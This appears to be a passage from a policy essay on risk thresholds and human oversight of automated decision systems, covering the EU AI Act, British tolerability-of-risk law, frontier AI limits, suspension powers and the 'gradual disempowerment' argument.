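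Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. He expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. Authorities presume that a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard has met the matching legal requirement.

The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. The legislature left these levels to the standards bodies, which have in turn left them to providers. Providers must write their criteria down, so an inspector can check whether they kept to them, but the people whose claims they decide may never see the criteria.

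DIN opened the draft to public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Comments may come too late to change the first edition. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if national members approve a draft at this stage, the two European standards bodies will skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this measure exceptional and temporary.

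Two features of the Act narrow the test further. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information, so on a literal reading it would exclude a serious risk that neither could reduce. The Act also excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's division by 26 would probably not have counted as AI.

### Oversight and monitoring after release

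The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments Green reviewed suggest that awareness is not enough. His proposal would require testing whether reviewers catch mistakes, but Article 14 does not. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

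Article 72 again makes the provider responsible for checking its own product, requiring it to keep collecting evidence about how the system performs after release and to correct any problems. The legislators considered this especially important for systems that keep learning, according to the annotated copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

The Union postponed much of this in 2026. The European Commission had proposed changes after consultations found practical problems that could jeopardise the start of the rules. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended dates:

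| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as welfare, exams and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' high-risk systems already in use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, as guidance |

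A benefits agency that starts using a system just before December 2027 would therefore have 32 more months to comply, unless it significantly changed the system's design. An agency that started a week later would have to comply at once.

### Britain's tolerability of risk

British safety law also leaves a great deal to judgement, but within numerical limits. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published its view of tolerable risk. For the public, the limits are the yearly risks of death mentioned earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

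Between those numbers, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can refuse an improvement only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident. A new valve would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for 30 years, which would prevent 1.2 deaths on average. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £2.4 million. The operator would probably have to install the valve if it cost £5 million, about twice the benefit, but not if it cost £50 million. The law sets no exact ratio. In a prosecution, the operator has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable.

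Teichmann thinks the AI Act works in much the same way. It is similar, but it requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, which is stricter wording because it doesn't mention cost. The Act also has no upper limit, such as 1 in 10,000, to constrain a provider that misjudges what is acceptable.

The British approach would also close a gap in the invented office's rules. When faulty software underpaid 800 claimants a month, nobody had to respond because the total error rate was 3.8%, below the 5% threshold. If each claimant lost £50 a month, the total loss was £480,000 a year. Under a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, the office would have to make a £500,000 repair that saved claimants that much in 13 months, whatever its total error rate was. The minister would still step in at 5%, but the office could not use a lower rate as a reason to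 do nothing.

Acceptable-loss thresholds have worked better for nuclear reactors than they might for welfare, partly because deaths are easier to count than unfair refusals of benefits. Someone would have to put a price on a missed rent payment, and claimants and the Treasury would probably disagree about what it should be.

### Limits for the most advanced AI

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly set their own limits. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced similar plans, not wanting to leave the matter to companies alone.

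Most limits that companies set concern what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, because developers can test for that before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that such limits give little information about how likely the harm is, or about dangers that no test of ability would reveal, such as discrimination. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a failure that would bring down an aircraft no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

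*Open Problems* also describes how developers compare a new model with different baselines, including their own previous model or a competitor's. This raises the same problem as the invented office's January reset. If each model is 10% riskier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want companies, governments, researchers and civil society to set the limits together, with a margin of safety because risk estimates are so uncertain. They concede that for rare disasters, estimates may give only a very broad range. This uncertainty is the best argument for setting limits on what a system can do, since a company can at least tell when it has crossed one. Joint deliberation would include people with no product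 to sell, but somebody would still have to decide when the participants disagreed.

In a harsher criticism, mainly of military uses, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to elected governments, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker standards than those for other dangerous technologies. According to them, Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

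Their history is somewhat too favorable to the nuclear industry. Starr had worked on commercial reactors, and he recommended an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, the same figure that Britain later adopted for the public. Technologists have long proposed limits, but the nuclear industry also had a regulator that could refuse permission to operate, which AI developers mostly lack.

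### Who can decide that outcomes have drifted too far?

A limit that suited a system in its first year may not suit it in its fifth. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try to plan for this by projecting each risk score forward. In their example, a job scores 0.62 for exposure to regulation, and the score rises by 0.05 a year. They check the projection at one, three and five years, find 0.77 at year three, and require a new decision then. But the score would pass the limit of 0.70 after about 19 months, so the job could stay automated for another 17 months before that decision. The quarterly reviews they also prescribe should catch this if reviewers measure the score again instead of just checking the scheduled decision date.

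When an arrangement has an expiry date, whoever wants it to continue has to justify it. The AI Act gives the Commission power to amend parts of the law, including the list of high-risk uses, for five years at a time. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends, and the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can revoke it at any time. But the power renews automatically unless one of them objects, so if neither is paying attention, it continues without anyone having to defend it. A firm expiry date would suit a benefits agency's permission to automate better than it would suit the 5% limit, because staff would take over the decisions if the permission lapsed, but nothing would replace the limit.

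A review is reliable only if its figures are, and an operator under pressure has reasons to choose flattering ones. Stronger arrangements, such as the federal check on states' food-aid reviews and England's reference test, use measurements made by someone other than the operator.

The amended AI Act helps by letting equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get a provider's documents through the national regulator. It also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, but they must then delete it. In the United States, the EEOC's proposal on employers' records would make checking for bias harder.

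Someone also needs the power to stop a system while people still disagree about it. China's regulator suspended its trading rule within days, but Robodebt continued for two years after the first tribunal rulings against it. The people who could stop Robodebt had approved it themselves, so stopping it meant admitting a mistake.

In Europe, national authorities can restrict or withdraw an AI system that breaks the rules. For systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, that power mostly belongs to the Commission's AI Office. If a national authority asks the office to investigate such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is about as long as MiDAS took to make 3,800 false fraud findings.

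Suspending the program can also harm claimants, who still need their money, so the order should specify what continues. An outside body could stop the office's program from refusing claims or raising debts but let it keep paying people, and staff could decide the doubtful cases. This would let some fraud through for a few weeks, but the office could try to recover that money later, and it is much harder to compensate a family that has lost its home.

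### Could people lose the means to correct drift?

All these powers depend on people being able to notice a problem and make an institution respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this ability may not last. Governments and companies serve people partly because of votes and consumer choice, but also because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people want, even if no machine rebelled. The changes would reinforce one another, since those who gained economic power could use it to shape politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become practically irreversible.

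Part of this fits the cases in earlier sections, where the people who challenged a system included a teacher in Massachusetts and, in Australia, recipients, lawyers, journalists and a tribunal member. Automation could remove some of these people without anyone deciding that they were no longer needed as a check. Arizona's layoffs of eligibility workers suggest that applicants can also lose the person who might have listened to them.

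The larger claim has less support. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that laws made in such a society might not survive if the state stopped needing workers. States that live on oil revenue offer the closest test, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. So a state that needs its people less may neglect them, but the historical record doesn't show that it must.

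AI could also make correction easier. A program run on behalf of claimants could check every decision letter and find the 800 people with double-counted wages in an afternoon. That would help only if the office had to provide the data and respond to the findings, and a tribunal or a minister would still have to enforce both requirements. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for the outcome they fear, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate one now.

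An agency can guard against the smaller danger without resolving the larger one. The invented office could have staff decide a random 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly claims from the original evidence, without seeing the program's answer. This would give it an independent measure of the program's error rate and maintain the skills it would need if the program were suspended. If each case took nine hours, as a food-aid review does, the work would take about 65 full-time staff. A director who wanted to save money would be tempted to cut those jobs first, so the minister or Parliament should set the rule that protects them.
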